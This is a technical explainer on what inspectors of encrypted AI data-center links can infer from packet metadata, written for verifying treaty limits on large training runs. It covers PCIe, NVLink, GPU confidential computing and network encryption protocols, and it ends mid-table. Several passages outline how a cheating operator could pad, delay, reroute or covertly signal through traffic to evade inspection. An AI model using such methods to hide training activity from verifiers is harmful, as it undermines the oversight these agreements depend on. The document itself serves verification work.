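# Traffic analysis of encrypted accelerator interconnects and data-center links

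## What an inspector of encrypted AI data-center links can see

Traffic analysis means inferring what a communication is about from its size, timing, volume and endpoints, without reading its content. In an AI data center, most communication runs between accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, and training them in a reasonable time takes thousands, so the chips exchange data constantly. The amount and timing of these exchanges depend on the computation being run, and much of this pattern remains visible when the data is encrypted.

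Interest in the traffic pattern comes largely from proposals to control AI development by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes halting the advance of dangerous AI capabilities while keeping current applications available. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs would have to register with a coalition of states, which would monitor it, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows terms from computer security for the two parties to such an arrangement. The prover runs the data center and must show compliance, and the verifier checks it.

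Suppose an agreement limits large training runs. The prover has declared its data center and encrypts its links, and the verifier has a record of the encrypted data that crossed them. From a complete record, the verifier can establish how much data passed between which machines, and when. If hundreds of servers exchanged large volumes in step for weeks, a conventional training run is a likely explanation, because answering users' requests does not require that exchange, although some scientific simulations might. A record showing little traffic is weaker evidence that no large training run took place, because the training may have stayed inside a group of machines whose internal links nobody recorded, or the prover may have used a method that synchronizes rarely. The encrypted data alone will not show which model ran, on what data or for what purpose.

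### The links, from the chip outward

Inside a server, a central processor (CPU) runs the operating system, fetches data and sends instructions to accelerators such as GPUs. The CPU and GPU usually communicate over PCIe, the same standard that connects graphics cards and disks in a desktop computer. This connection carries commands, training data, prompts and finished outputs. Some newer machines add a faster private link between the two. According to NVIDIA's technical overview, the Rubin platform uses a link called NVLink-C2C for traffic between CPU and GPU, and keeps PCIe for the host and other devices.

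Accelerators exchange data over a scale-up link, a very fast connection within a server or rack. NVIDIA's version is NVLink. In its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, NVLink switches connect each of the 72 GPUs to all the others, and each GPU has about fourteen times as much capacity on NVLink as on PCIe. The scale-out network, which uses Ethernet or InfiniBand, joins servers and racks within a data center. Operators often group accelerators into a pod, a unit whose outside traffic can be measured or limited. Many sites also have a storage network, which carries training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and checkpoints, the copies that operators save during training. A few fibres leaving the building carry users' requests, the responses, diagnostics and administrators' sessions.

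Network engineers call traffic between the data center and the outside world north-south, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west. North-south traffic has to cross the edge of the facility, provided that no other link leaves the building. East-west traffic need not cross any particular point, so an inspector can miss it more easily. Cankaya (2026) explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap at one level of the network catches traffic at that level and traffic bound for higher levels, but misses whatever stays below. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so according to Cankaya, an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without any of its traffic crossing a tap on the links between pods.

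Some sites also run storage and ordinary Ethernet traffic through shared switches. A verifier there would have to separate the traffic by addresses and headers instead of by following cables.

### What encryption hides and what it preserves

AES-GCM is a common choice for encrypting fast links. The sender and receiver share a secret key. For each message, the sender picks a number it has never used with that key and encrypts a counter built on that number, which produces a stream of seemingly random bits exactly as long as the message. It combines this stream with the message bit by bit to get the ciphertext. The sender then computes a short tag, usually 16 bytes, from the key, the ciphertext and any header that must stay readable. To detect tampering, the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

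The length on the wire is therefore:

length on the wire = length of message + tag + headers

AES-GCM turns a 4,096-byte message into 4,096 bytes of ciphertext plus a small, largely predictable addition. If the link splits long messages into packets of a standard size, individual packets look alike, but their number still reveals the message's length. Dedicated hardware encrypts the data as it streams through, so the message leaves at almost the same time as it would unencrypted. AES-GCM also doesn't merge messages, so a sender who wants to disguise their size or timing has to add padding (meaningless bytes or packets), which uses bandwidth.

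An inspector of an encrypted link can still see metadata, which is everything about the traffic except its content, including addresses, header fields, sizes, times and counts. Researchers have studied this metadata most thoroughly on the web. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper uses the pattern of packets to identify the page a person visits over an encrypted connection.

Data centers vary in how much of their internal traffic they encrypt. NVIDIA advertises encryption of CPU-to-GPU, GPU-to-GPU and device traffic throughout the Vera Rubin rack as part of confidential computing, which is hardware protection that hides data and code from the machine's operator while they are in use. In the older Hopper generation, Cankaya notes, software encrypts the data and passes it over PCIe through a staging buffer, which is unprotected memory shared between a protected virtual machine and the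 GPU. Using this buffer measurably slows transfers, so encryption changes the timing of Hopper traffic. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips do not encrypt their interconnects, and Cankaya judged in April 2026 that most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted internal networks.

Accounts differ on whether traffic on the outside link is still encrypted when it reaches the facility. According to Cankaya's analysis of taps, the provider typically removes TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, at its own distribution points before the data reach the facility, so traffic at the boundary is often plaintext. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe packets that arrive encrypted and are decrypted by a gateway inside the building. Both arrangements probably exist, and a verifier would have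 to establish which one a given site uses.

What an inspector can read also depends on who holds the encryption keys. If the server's own software encrypts a link, the prover can save the keys and hand them over after the session ends, so the inspector can decrypt the recorded traffic. Confidential computing withholds the keys from the operator by design. If the protected hardware discards them, even a willing prover cannot decrypt the recording later. Traffic analysis is most useful in that case, or when the prover refuses to disclose content.

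### Where the measurement takes place

**A tap on the wire** copies the signal as it passes. On optical fibre, a passive splitter can do this by diverting a small fraction of the light, with no electronics on the live link. The copy preserves the length, direction and arrival time of every packet, along with any unencrypted header. Cankaya cites a commercial tap, built for financial record-keeping, that timestamps packets to within 100 trillionths of a second. The verifier can own the tap, which removes one reason to doubt the figures. Nobody can passively split a fast copper link, so either the tap has to capture and re-transmit the signal or the manufacturer has to modify the switch. The NVLink connections inside current NVIDIA racks are copper.

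**A switch** joins many links, so an inspector can use one device to see which endpoints exchange data. Switches count packets and bytes on each port, and many can export flow records, which summarize a conversation between two endpoints by its addresses, start and end times, packets and bytes. These records omit the order and spacing of individual packets. NVIDIA's NVLink switches can also add up numbers from several GPUs in transit, which the company says cuts the traffic of one common training operation by up to half. Two sites doing the same work could therefore produce quite different totals, depending on what their switches do with the data.

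The host computer sets up transfers between CPU and GPU, and its software can log the size and time of each one before the hardware splits it into packets. Under confidential computing, the host cannot read the content but still handles the encrypted transfers. It cannot directly observe data sent between GPUs over NVLink.

**Counters on a GPU or network adapter** supply the coarsest record. They give only a byte count, the total data crossing a link in a stated interval. For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) installed a monitoring program on two servers with two GPUs each. It read network counters for traffic between the servers and PCIe counters for traffic within them. The counters responded almost instantly, but the program sampled them every 15 seconds and the charts averaged the samples over five minutes. The charts therefore showed the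 volume of traffic but flattened the rapid bursts of a training run into a line.

Traffic volume alone is enough for some purposes, such as checking a bandwidth cap, an enforced upper limit on the rate at which a pod or server may send or receive data. The weakness of byte counters is that the inspector has to trust whoever reports them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would have the prover attest that the monitoring covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the figures, and the value of the byte count depends on both assurances.

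### How training and inference communicate

Training repeats one cycle a great many times. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of examples and produces predictions. In the backward pass the accelerators work backward from the errors and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for every weight in the model, the direction and size of a correction. To go faster, the operator runs many copies of the model, each on its own share of the examples, an arrangement called data parallelism. The copies must then agree on a common correction. With *N* copies whose gradients are *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, each copy needs the average

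*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

before it adjusts its weights. This step is gradient synchronization. The usual way to perform it is an all-reduce, in which every accelerator contributes its own numbers and ends up with the combined result. An all-reduce is one example of a collective operation, a communication step in which many accelerators combine or exchange data together.

In the standard method, the next cycle cannot start until the exchange is complete, so traffic comes in regular, simultaneous bursts. NVIDIA describes the same pattern in power use, which falls across a training cluster's GPUs each time they stop computing to communicate.

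The prover's choice of software changes the sequence and size of the messages, even when the model and the examples stay the same. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's training runs, each accelerator stored only a slice of the model. The forward pass therefore required an all-gather, which assembles the slices, and the backward pass required a reduce-scatter, which sums the gradients and sends each accelerator the part it needs.

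Other traffic arises because one copy of a large model occupies many accelerators:

- In tensor parallelism they split individual calculations and exchange partial results within the layers of the model.
- In pipeline parallelism each holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next; in training, gradients return along the same path.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialized sub-networks, the experts. These sit on different accelerators, so the traffic is bursty and varies with the text.

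All three occur in both training and inference (the use of a finished model), so heavy traffic inside a rack is poor evidence of either.

During inference, a model receives a request, runs forward passes to generate the answer token by token, and sends a response. There is no backward pass and there are no gradients, so separate copies of the model don't need to exchange data. An Alignment Forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, calls the communication between models during inference "thin and sparse", but machines that share a single copy communicate much more. Cankaya reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek spread one unit for reading prompts over four servers and one for generating answers over eighteen. A system divided this way also has to move intermediate results from the first group to the second. Loading a model's weights at the start causes another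 burst of traffic. The contrast between training and inference traffic therefore appears only at a boundary drawn around whole copies of the model, and an inspector who measures traffic between individual servers could mistake ordinary inference for training.

Low-communication training makes training traffic less distinctive. Groups of accelerators work separately for many steps between synchronizations, so the regular bursts of traffic become infrequent.

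### A prover who may cheat

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how to check that a known data center is not conducting a large training run, assuming that a well-resourced state may try to evade the check. They expect that classifying chips' workloads from non-invasive measurements, such as power consumption, would be difficult under that assumption. They are more hopeful about limiting bandwidth, for instance by giving a group of 128 chips fast internal links and an outside connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients.

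The prover in such schemes is neither honest nor openly hostile. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adopts a model from cryptography, the covert adversary, who owns the hardware, cooperates with the inspection and breaks the rules if the odds look good. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. This helps the verifier, who can rely on random checks, because a covert cheater has to escape every one of them. Ambiguous evidence weakens the deterrent. A strange burst of traffic may come from a violation or from a faulty cable, and a prover who can plausibly blame the cable faces a smaller *C*.

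The more serious difficulty for traffic analysis is that the prover controls both ends of every link. Website fingerprinting usually targets people who are not trying to imitate a different page, whereas a prover writes the software that sends and receives the traffic. It can choose the size of messages, delay, pad or reroute them, and train at a pace that resembles something else. It can also hide information in packet timing or unused header fields. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording fingerprints of all traffic at the facility's edge, and their device would also rewrite headers and re-time packets to block these hidden channels. Their design, like any traffic record, depends on physical monitoring of the site, because an unrecorded cable would defeat it.

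How much this matters depends on the rule. Cankaya argues that aggregates such as the share of computing spent on training are not sufficient against covert development or deployment, and reveal little about compliance with rules such as a list of approved models or a ban on particular uses. Checking a limit on large training runs takes less information. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. A prover planning a violation of that size would have to keep up the disguise on a great many links throughout that time, which would slow its training.

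## What GPU confidential computing leaves visible on PCIe and NVLink

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, whose main chip is the H100. The customer's program starts in a protected virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key the operator does not hold. NVIDIA's design assumes that a hostile operator can read and alter anything on the PCIe link to the GPU, so the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. This still leaves a good deal of metadata readable, mostly to software on the host computer and much less to anyone tapping a cable.

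NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPU confidential computing works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, fills in many of the details by experiment. The researchers used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a protected virtual machine because their setup did not yet support several. They altered NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record each exchange, and substituted their own copy of an encryption library to catch calls from NVIDIA's closed-source software. They report each leak as a weakness because they were studying what a hostile host could learn, but a verifier might be able to use the same leaks as evidence.

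### One transfer, step by step

Before a program can copy a model's weights from the virtual machine to the GPU, the NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU agree on a secret. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol with which devices identify themselves and set up encrypted sessions. They derive all the session keys from this secret, 44 of them on an H100. Most belong to the GPU's copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of its memory.

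The host can tell when a session begins, but it cannot work out the keys. An observer outside the building may also notice the start of a session, because in the procedure Gu and colleagues describe, software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates with an online NVIDIA service. The virtual machine has the keys, so a prover who controls its software could in principle save them for an inspector.

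The CPU then encrypts the weights with AES-GCM in private memory, hidden from the host, and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer, which the host can read. The host can now see the ciphertext's length, its location in memory and when it arrived. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the CPU. The data crosses the PCIe link, where a probe could count the bytes. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the weights and stores them in a protected region of GPU memory that the host cannot read. Results return by the same route in reverse.

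A large transfer passes through the staging buffer in pieces. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured them on a server with eight B200s, from the generation after Hopper. While 8.25 GiB moved from GPU to CPU, they counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, which matched the size of the buffer. A transfer of *S* bytes therefore takes roughly

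number of pieces = *S* / 517,000

so 10 GB of weights would pass through in about 19,000 pieces. Asad and Grunseid did their counting inside the virtual machine and did not test what the host could count, but the host has access to the buffer and could watch it fill and empty.

The duration of a transfer also indicates its size, but only for large transfers. Each transfer has a fixed setup time, and encryption then adds about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte. By the paper's throughput figures, copying 4 KB took about 31 microseconds and copying 64 KB about 35, and ordinary noise could hide that difference. Copying 64 MB took about 7 milliseconds. An observer who could only time the transfers would recognize when a model was being loaded but could not tell small messages apart.

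### What the host can read

Gu and colleagues found six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found that five expose some metadata or timing, but they could not assess the sixth.

The driver sends management commands to the GPU's control processor through queues in shared memory. Gu and colleagues identified the commands using 1,588 codes from NVIDIA's development kit. The driver encrypts each command and the GPU encrypts its reply, but the records around them stay in plaintext, including a sequence number, the number of memory blocks that a message fills, and pointers to the next message to read or write. If a message fills more than one block, the host can infer its type with high accuracy.

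The host can find these queues easily because a table lists their addresses, and the table's first entry is its own address. To find the table, the host can scan memory one 4,096-byte page at a time for a page that begins with its own address. A hostile host could also change the pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, even though the host cannot read their content.

The control processor also moves small amounts of data for the driver. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 of these transfers (3,941 writes and 453 reads) during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the command took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Someone timing the transfers could therefore tell large ones from small ones, but could learn little else. This is of limited use for detecting training,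 because the driver uses this path for its own memory management, while a program's data and weights take another. Gu and colleagues took their timings in the driver and did not carry out the attack from the host.

Queue pointers are also exposed on two other paths, fault reporting and unified virtual memory. When a program on the GPU accesses memory it should not, the GPU writes an encrypted report to a shared buffer and advances a pointer that the host can read. The host can therefore count the faults, but they are rare. Unified virtual memory gives the CPU and GPU a single range of addresses and moves data between them as needed. Its startup channel has readable pointers and completion signals, but the channels that do the work afterward keep theirs encrypted or inside the GPU's protected memory.

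The host could learn when a job released its GPU memory, and perhaps how much, from the commands used to erase it. When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends commands to overwrite the old contents. It signs these commands to prevent tampering but does not encrypt them, and the host can also read the GPU's completion signals.

Gu and colleagues could not confirm how CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, protects each kind of data it handles. CUDA's data path is the most important one to assess, since it carries the training data, the weights, the program code and the instructions that start each computation. NVIDIA keeps the relevant parts of CUDA closed, so the researchers could only observe it collecting its encryption keys and reason about what it ought to encrypt. Their evidence is therefore stronger for management traffic than for the traffic of the training run itself.

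The host can also get information from the GPU's control registers, which are small storage cells for settings and status. It normally reads them through a 16 MB range of PCIe addresses. Gu and colleagues read the entire range four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not publicly documented what each register does, so it is unclear whether any of the 1,042 hold counters that an inspector could use.

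Nearly everything described so far is in the host computer's memory, so a tap on the network cables outside the server would catch none of it. A probe on the PCIe link would catch whatever the GPU fetches, including some of the plaintext queue records, but PCIe usually runs over copper, which is hard to tap. The practical way to collect this evidence is through software on the host, which the prover controls, so a verifier would have to trust that software or replace it.

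### Commands, delays and traffic between servers

To run a model, the CPU starts a long series of small programs, called kernels, on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing increases the time to start each kernel from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. This increase does not depend on how much data the kernel handles. On a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, starting a kernel took about 31 microseconds.

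An observer could see a regular pattern in the timing of these kernel starts. In one test, Asad and Grunseid imitated a language model that needed about 181 kernel starts for each round of output tokens. Confidential computing made this workload 2.41 times slower. The slowdown fell to 4 percent when they used a CUDA graph, which records the whole round in advance and starts it with one instruction. The number of starts per round therefore depends on whether the software uses CUDA graphs.

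It is unclear whether the host can count these kernel starts. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted command channel of the GPU's control processor, whose plaintext records the host can read. They cite Gu and colleagues in support, but that team could not observe how CUDA starts kernels and suggested that it may use a different engine with better-protected queues. If it does, the host would have to infer the timing of kernel starts from movements in the staging buffer.

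Software versions also affect the timing. Serving programs normally copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. Confidential computing makes the GPU wait for this copy, which cut throughput by 34 to 39 percent on an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular serving program. With a patch that moved the copying to a separate worker, another model on a single GPU lost less than 1 percent of its throughput in most tests. A verifier who learned to recognize a workload by its timing on one version might fail to recognize it on the next.

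Confidential computing also reroutes traffic between servers. Network adapters can ordinarily use GPUDirect RDMA to read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. Gradients synchronized between servers during training would therefore pass through a staging buffer at each end, where the host can see how much data moved and when. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this traffic.

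The detour is slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of 3 GB per second for confidential H100 instances in the cloud, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential computing. A prover who used the detour to hide a run across hundreds of servers would slow it greatly, and would give the hosts a better view of the gradient traffic than they have in ordinary operation.

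### Encrypting PCIe in hardware

The staging buffer exists because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has defined two additions to the standard that remove the need for the buffer. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) sets out how a virtual machine checks a device and admits it to the virtual machine's trusted area. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the packets on the link in hardware. With both, the GPU can read private memory directly. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are the matching CPU features.

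IDE encrypts each packet's payload and protects its header against tampering, but leaves the header readable. The header contains the packet type (such as read or write), the data length, the memory address and the identity of the requesting device. An optional feature, partial header encryption, hides the lower part of the address and the markers that show which bytes of a word are in use. It leaves the length readable, so an observer can still add up the lengths to obtain the volume of traffic.

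A device can apply IDE as a link stream or a selective stream. A link stream protects traffic between two directly connected ports, so a switch between the CPU and the GPU decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next link. A selective stream protects traffic between two chosen endpoints, and switches along the way route its packets by the readable headers without holding the key. An inspector with access to a PCIe switch could therefore obtain the content of a link stream but only the metadata of a selective stream.

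Hardware encryption would make the inspector's work harder in one respect, because the GPU would read private memory directly and the host would no longer handle the ciphertext or see the staging buffer. The inspector would then have only the packet headers on the PCIe link, which are harder to reach.

Sources disagree about whether B200 systems already use direct access with inline encryption instead of staging buffers. NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell has separate sections on the two methods. Cankaya writes that Blackwell's inline encryption eliminates the buffers, but adds that the B200 uses PCIe 5.0, which has no native support for TDISP, and that only the later B300 officially supports PCIe 6.0.

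Evidence up to mid-2026 indicates that B200 systems encrypt PCIe transfers in software and pass them through staging buffers, whatever the hardware may support. Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, under which both Hopper and Blackwell supported encrypted transfers only through staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid (June 2026) found the buffers still in use with version 595, and describe TDISP as not yet shipping on their combination of hardware and software. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption only in February 2026. A driver update could change how B200 systems encrypt transfers, so a verifier should record the driver version at each inspection.

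### NVLink by generation

In an eight-GPU H100 server, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink through four switches. NVIDIA's early software let a protected virtual machine use only one confidential GPU. The company later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which, according to its announcement, covers all eight GPUs and the four switches. But this mode encrypts only the traffic on PCIe. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, explain that the company left NVLink unencrypted for speed, and Chrapek and colleagues also list the H100's NVLink as unprotected. Anyone who tapped these links could read the gradients directly.

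NVIDIA built encryption circuits into NVLink for Blackwell. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption will run at or near the full speed of the link. Software support came later. One user in the thread found that NVLink did not appear in a protected virtual machine with eight GPUs, and a later post confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590. NVIDIA now advertises encrypted NVLink for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, and for the whole rack with Vera Rubin.

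Asad and Grunseid measured a larger slowdown from encryption on four B200s than "near full speed" suggests. Bandwidth fell by about 11 percent when the copy engines moved the data and by about 18 percent when the GPU's main processors did. An all-reduce slowed from 185 to 156 GB per second, and an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, from 149 to 130. The paper gives both losses as 10 percent, but its figures work out to about 16 and 13 percent. The delay for a small write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

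Confidential computing slowed training moderately in most cases. A 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 15.8 seconds for work that took 13.95 seconds without it, a 13 percent increase. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11 percent longer. Asad and Grunseid put the training slowdown at 10 to 13 percent and attribute all of it to encrypted communication between GPUs. That range excludes a third run, in which the 41-billion-parameter model used 8-bit arithmetic and took 24 percent longer.

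These figures suggest that encryption lengthens the training cycle but leaves its pattern visible to traffic analysis. The GPUs still have to exchange the same results at the same stages of the computation, and none of the measurements indicates padding or deliberate delays.

It is harder to establish what an observer can see of an encrypted NVLink packet, because NVIDIA does not seem to have published the format. A forum user who asked for documentation could not find any. To route each packet, the switches need either a readable destination or a key. It is not publicly known which header fields stay readable, whether packets reveal their exact length, or whether a switch can decrypt the payload.

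Asad and Grunseid note that confidential computing blocks multicast, in which an NVLink switch copies one GPU's data to several others. This fits a design in which each pair of GPUs has its own key, so one GPU could not decrypt a packet encrypted for another. Gu and colleagues expected confidential systems with several GPUs to work this way. If the switches hold no keys, they also cannot add up gradients in transit, so a site that turns encryption on might send more data over NVLink for the same training run. Neither paper tested this.

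NVIDIA GPUs normally count the bytes they send over NVLink, and researchers have exploited such counters in laboratory attacks, along with the delays that arise when programs compete for a link. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode disables GPU profiling tools and fine-grained timers to prevent side-channel leaks. Public sources do not establish whether the NVLink byte counters still work in this mode, or whether the host, the virtual machine or the switches' management software could read them. A verifier planning to rely on these counters would first need to test them on a machine in confidential mode.

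### AMD, Google and Amazon

Cankaya, an outside analyst, says that AMD's Instinct chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and chips from Cerebras and Groq leave their interconnects unencrypted. Vendors can change their products, so before relying on this claim, a verifier should confirm it with the vendor for the exact chip and software version at the site.

AMD's EPYC processors offer protected virtual machines, and Gu and colleagues used them to host their NVIDIA GPUs. That protection covers the virtual machine's memory, but it does not imply that AMD's Instinct accelerators encrypt the data they send each other.

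The table shows what an observer could learn from each link.

| Link | Hidden | Visible | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe with a staging buffer (H100; B200 as tested to mid-2026) | Management commands and replies; data and weights, if CUDA encrypts them as expected | Size, time and memory location of transfers; some queue pointers; commands to erase memory | Host software; in part, a probe on the PCIe link |
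| PCIe with IDE and TDISP | Payload; optionally, part of the address | Packet type, length, requesting device and time | A probe on the PCIe link, or a PCIe switch on the route |
| NVLink on H100 (Protected PCIe mode) | Nothing | Content and all metadata | Anyone who can tap the links or switches inside the server |
| NVLink on B200 and B300 | Payload | Probably volume and timing; readable header fields and counters not publicly documented | Probably anyone who can tap the links; access through the switches or host unknown |
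| Network between servers with confidential GPUs | Content, if the virtual machines encrypt it | Size, time and endpoints | Both hosts, and a tap on the network |
| Links between AMD Instinct, Google TPU or AWS Trainium chips | Nothing, according to Cankaya | Content and all metadata | Anyone who can tap the links |

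## Readable fields under MACsec, IPsec and PSP on cluster networks

Data sent between servers crosses the scale-out network, where the operator can choose among several encryption protocols. The protocol determines which headers an inspector can read and where along the route the encryption ends.

One small transfer is enough to compare the protocols. During training, server A writes 4 KB (4,096 bytes) of gradients into server B's memory using remote direct memory access (RDMA). A's network adapter sends the data, and B's adapter stores it without involving B's CPU.

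### The write without encryption

InfiniBand, a type of network developed for supercomputers, has RDMA built in. Many AI clusters use RDMA over Ethernet with RoCEv2 (RDMA over Converged Ethernet, version 2), which puts InfiniBand's transport headers inside ordinary internet packets. These headers contain the memory addresses, remote keys and operation codes, as the networking blog nwktimes (2025) explains.

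If the network accepts long enough packets, the whole write fits into one Ethernet frame of 4,174 bytes:

| Part of the frame | Bytes | What an inspector can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | Hardware addresses of the sender and of the next device on the route |
| IPv4 header | 20 | Network addresses of A and B, packet length, priority class, congestion marks |
| UDP header | 8 | Port 4791, which identifies RoCEv2; a source port that often differs between connections |
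| Base transport header | 12 | Operation (here a write), destination queue pair, packet sequence number |
| RDMA extended header | 16 | Memory address on B, remote key, total length of the write |
| Data | 4,096 | The gradients |
| Checksums | 8 | Nothing about the workload |

A queue pair is one end of an RDMA connection, and the remote key is a code that authorizes A to write to a particular region of B's memory. B confirms receipt with a 66-byte acknowledgement frame.

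An inspector who can read these headers hardly needs traffic analysis. A single write can be up to 2 GB. The adapter splits a large write into many packets, but the first packet's header includes the total length.

### MACsec: one cable at a time

MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE) encrypts traffic on a single Ethernet cable. It leaves the two hardware addresses readable and inserts a tag after them. The tag contains a code that identifies the frame as MACsec, a few flags, a key number and a packet number that rises by one with each frame. It may also contain an 8-byte identifier for the sender. MACsec encrypts everything after the tag, including the network addresses, the ports and all the RDMA headers, and adds a 16-byte authentication tag at the end. In total, MACsec adds 24 bytes to the example, or 32 with the sender's identifier.

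The standard also lets the operator leave the first 30 or 50 bytes of the protected part readable, which is just enough to expose the network addresses and ports of an IPv4 or IPv6 packet.

Without that option, a tap on A's cable reveals little. Large data centers usually route traffic between racks by network address, and each router replaces the hardware addresses as it passes the packet on. The readable addresses then identify only the devices at the two ends of the cable, so the inspector can see that A sent a frame of about 4.2 KB to its switch, but not that B was the destination. With taps on A's and B's cables, the inspector could try to match frames by length and time, but this would be difficult during an all-reduce, when hundreds of servers send frames of the same length at once.

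A switch, however, needs the network address to forward the packet, so it decrypts the frame, reads the address and encrypts the packet again for the next cable. Anyone with access to the switch's internal data or monitoring port can therefore read the whole packet, including the gradients.

### IPsec: from end to end

IPsec encrypts traffic between two endpoints, which may be servers or gateways at the edge of a site. The switches between them forward packets without a key, so an inspector can read the same fields on every cable and in every switch along the path.

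IPsec's packet format is the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP). The standard *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005), also known as RFC 4303, lists the fields that travel in plaintext. They include the security parameters index (SPI), a number that tells the receiver which key and settings to use; a sequence number that rises by one with each packet; and the initialization vector, the starting value for the encryption.

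In transport mode, ESP keeps the packet's original IP header and encrypts what follows. For the example write:

- **Readable:** the addresses of A and B, the packet length, the priority class and congestion marks, the SPI, the sequence number and the initialization vector.
- **Hidden:** the UDP ports, the operation, the queue pair, the RDMA sequence number, the memory address, the remote key and the stated length of the write.

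The inspector can no longer confirm from the headers that the packet is an RDMA transfer, because the port number, 4791, is hidden. The packet's length still gives the size of the write.

In tunnel mode, ESP encrypts the original IP header as well and adds a new one. If the tunnel runs from server to server, the new header has the same two addresses as the original. If it runs between gateways, an inspector on the path between them sees only the gateways' addresses and cannot tell which servers are communicating. The path from each server to its gateway lies outside the tunnel, so an inspector there can read the whole packet unless another protocol protects it.

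Hopps, in *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, the standard known as RFC 9347, works out the overhead of tunnel mode with AES-GCM:

20 (new IP header) + 8 (ESP header) + 8 (initialization vector) + 2 (trailer) + 16 (authentication tag) = 54 bytes

ESP aligns its fields to multiples of four bytes, so the example needs 2 more bytes, for a total overhead of 56 bytes. Transport mode adds only 36 because it needs no new IP header.

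### PSP and its adjustable offset

Google developed PSP (PSP Security Protocol) because it found IPsec unsuitable for its data centers. According to *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022), encrypting internal traffic in software took about 0.7 percent of Google's processing power. Network adapters could encrypt the traffic instead, but IPsec would require each adapter to store the state of every connection, about 5 GB for 10 million connections. PSP lets an adapter derive the key for an incoming packet from a secret stored in the adapter and the SPI in the packet's header.

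PSP keeps the original IP header and adds a UDP header and a PSP header after it. The rest of the original packet follows, and an authentication tag completes it. The PSP header is 16 bytes long in the layout that Docs.rs' *psp_security 0.3.1*, a third-party implementation, documents. The example therefore grows by

8 (UDP header) + 16 (PSP header) + 16 (authentication tag) = 40 bytes

A Linux patch series archived by Openwall (2025) allows for the same 40 bytes. An optional field for virtual networks adds 8 more.

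An inspector can identify individual connections more easily under PSP than under IPsec. Each connection can have its own key, and so its own SPI, whereas an IPsec tunnel may combine many connections under one SPI. PSP also varies the source port of the new UDP header between connections so switches can spread the load over several paths. Google's engineers listed per-connection monitoring among their design goals in netdevconf's *PSP security protocol* (2024), a presentation to Linux network developers. The same slides describe the initialization vector as a reading of the adapter's high-precision clock. If A's adapter follows this design, each packet carries a readable record of when the adapter sent it.

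The operator can also choose how much of the original packet to leave readable. The PSP header contains a crypt offset, which counts the units of 4 bytes before encryption begins. The test cases in Google's *psp-open-source project* include an offset that exposes the original port numbers. Applying the offset to the RoCEv2 headers gives these settings:

| Crypt offset | Readable bytes | What becomes readable |
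|---|---|---|
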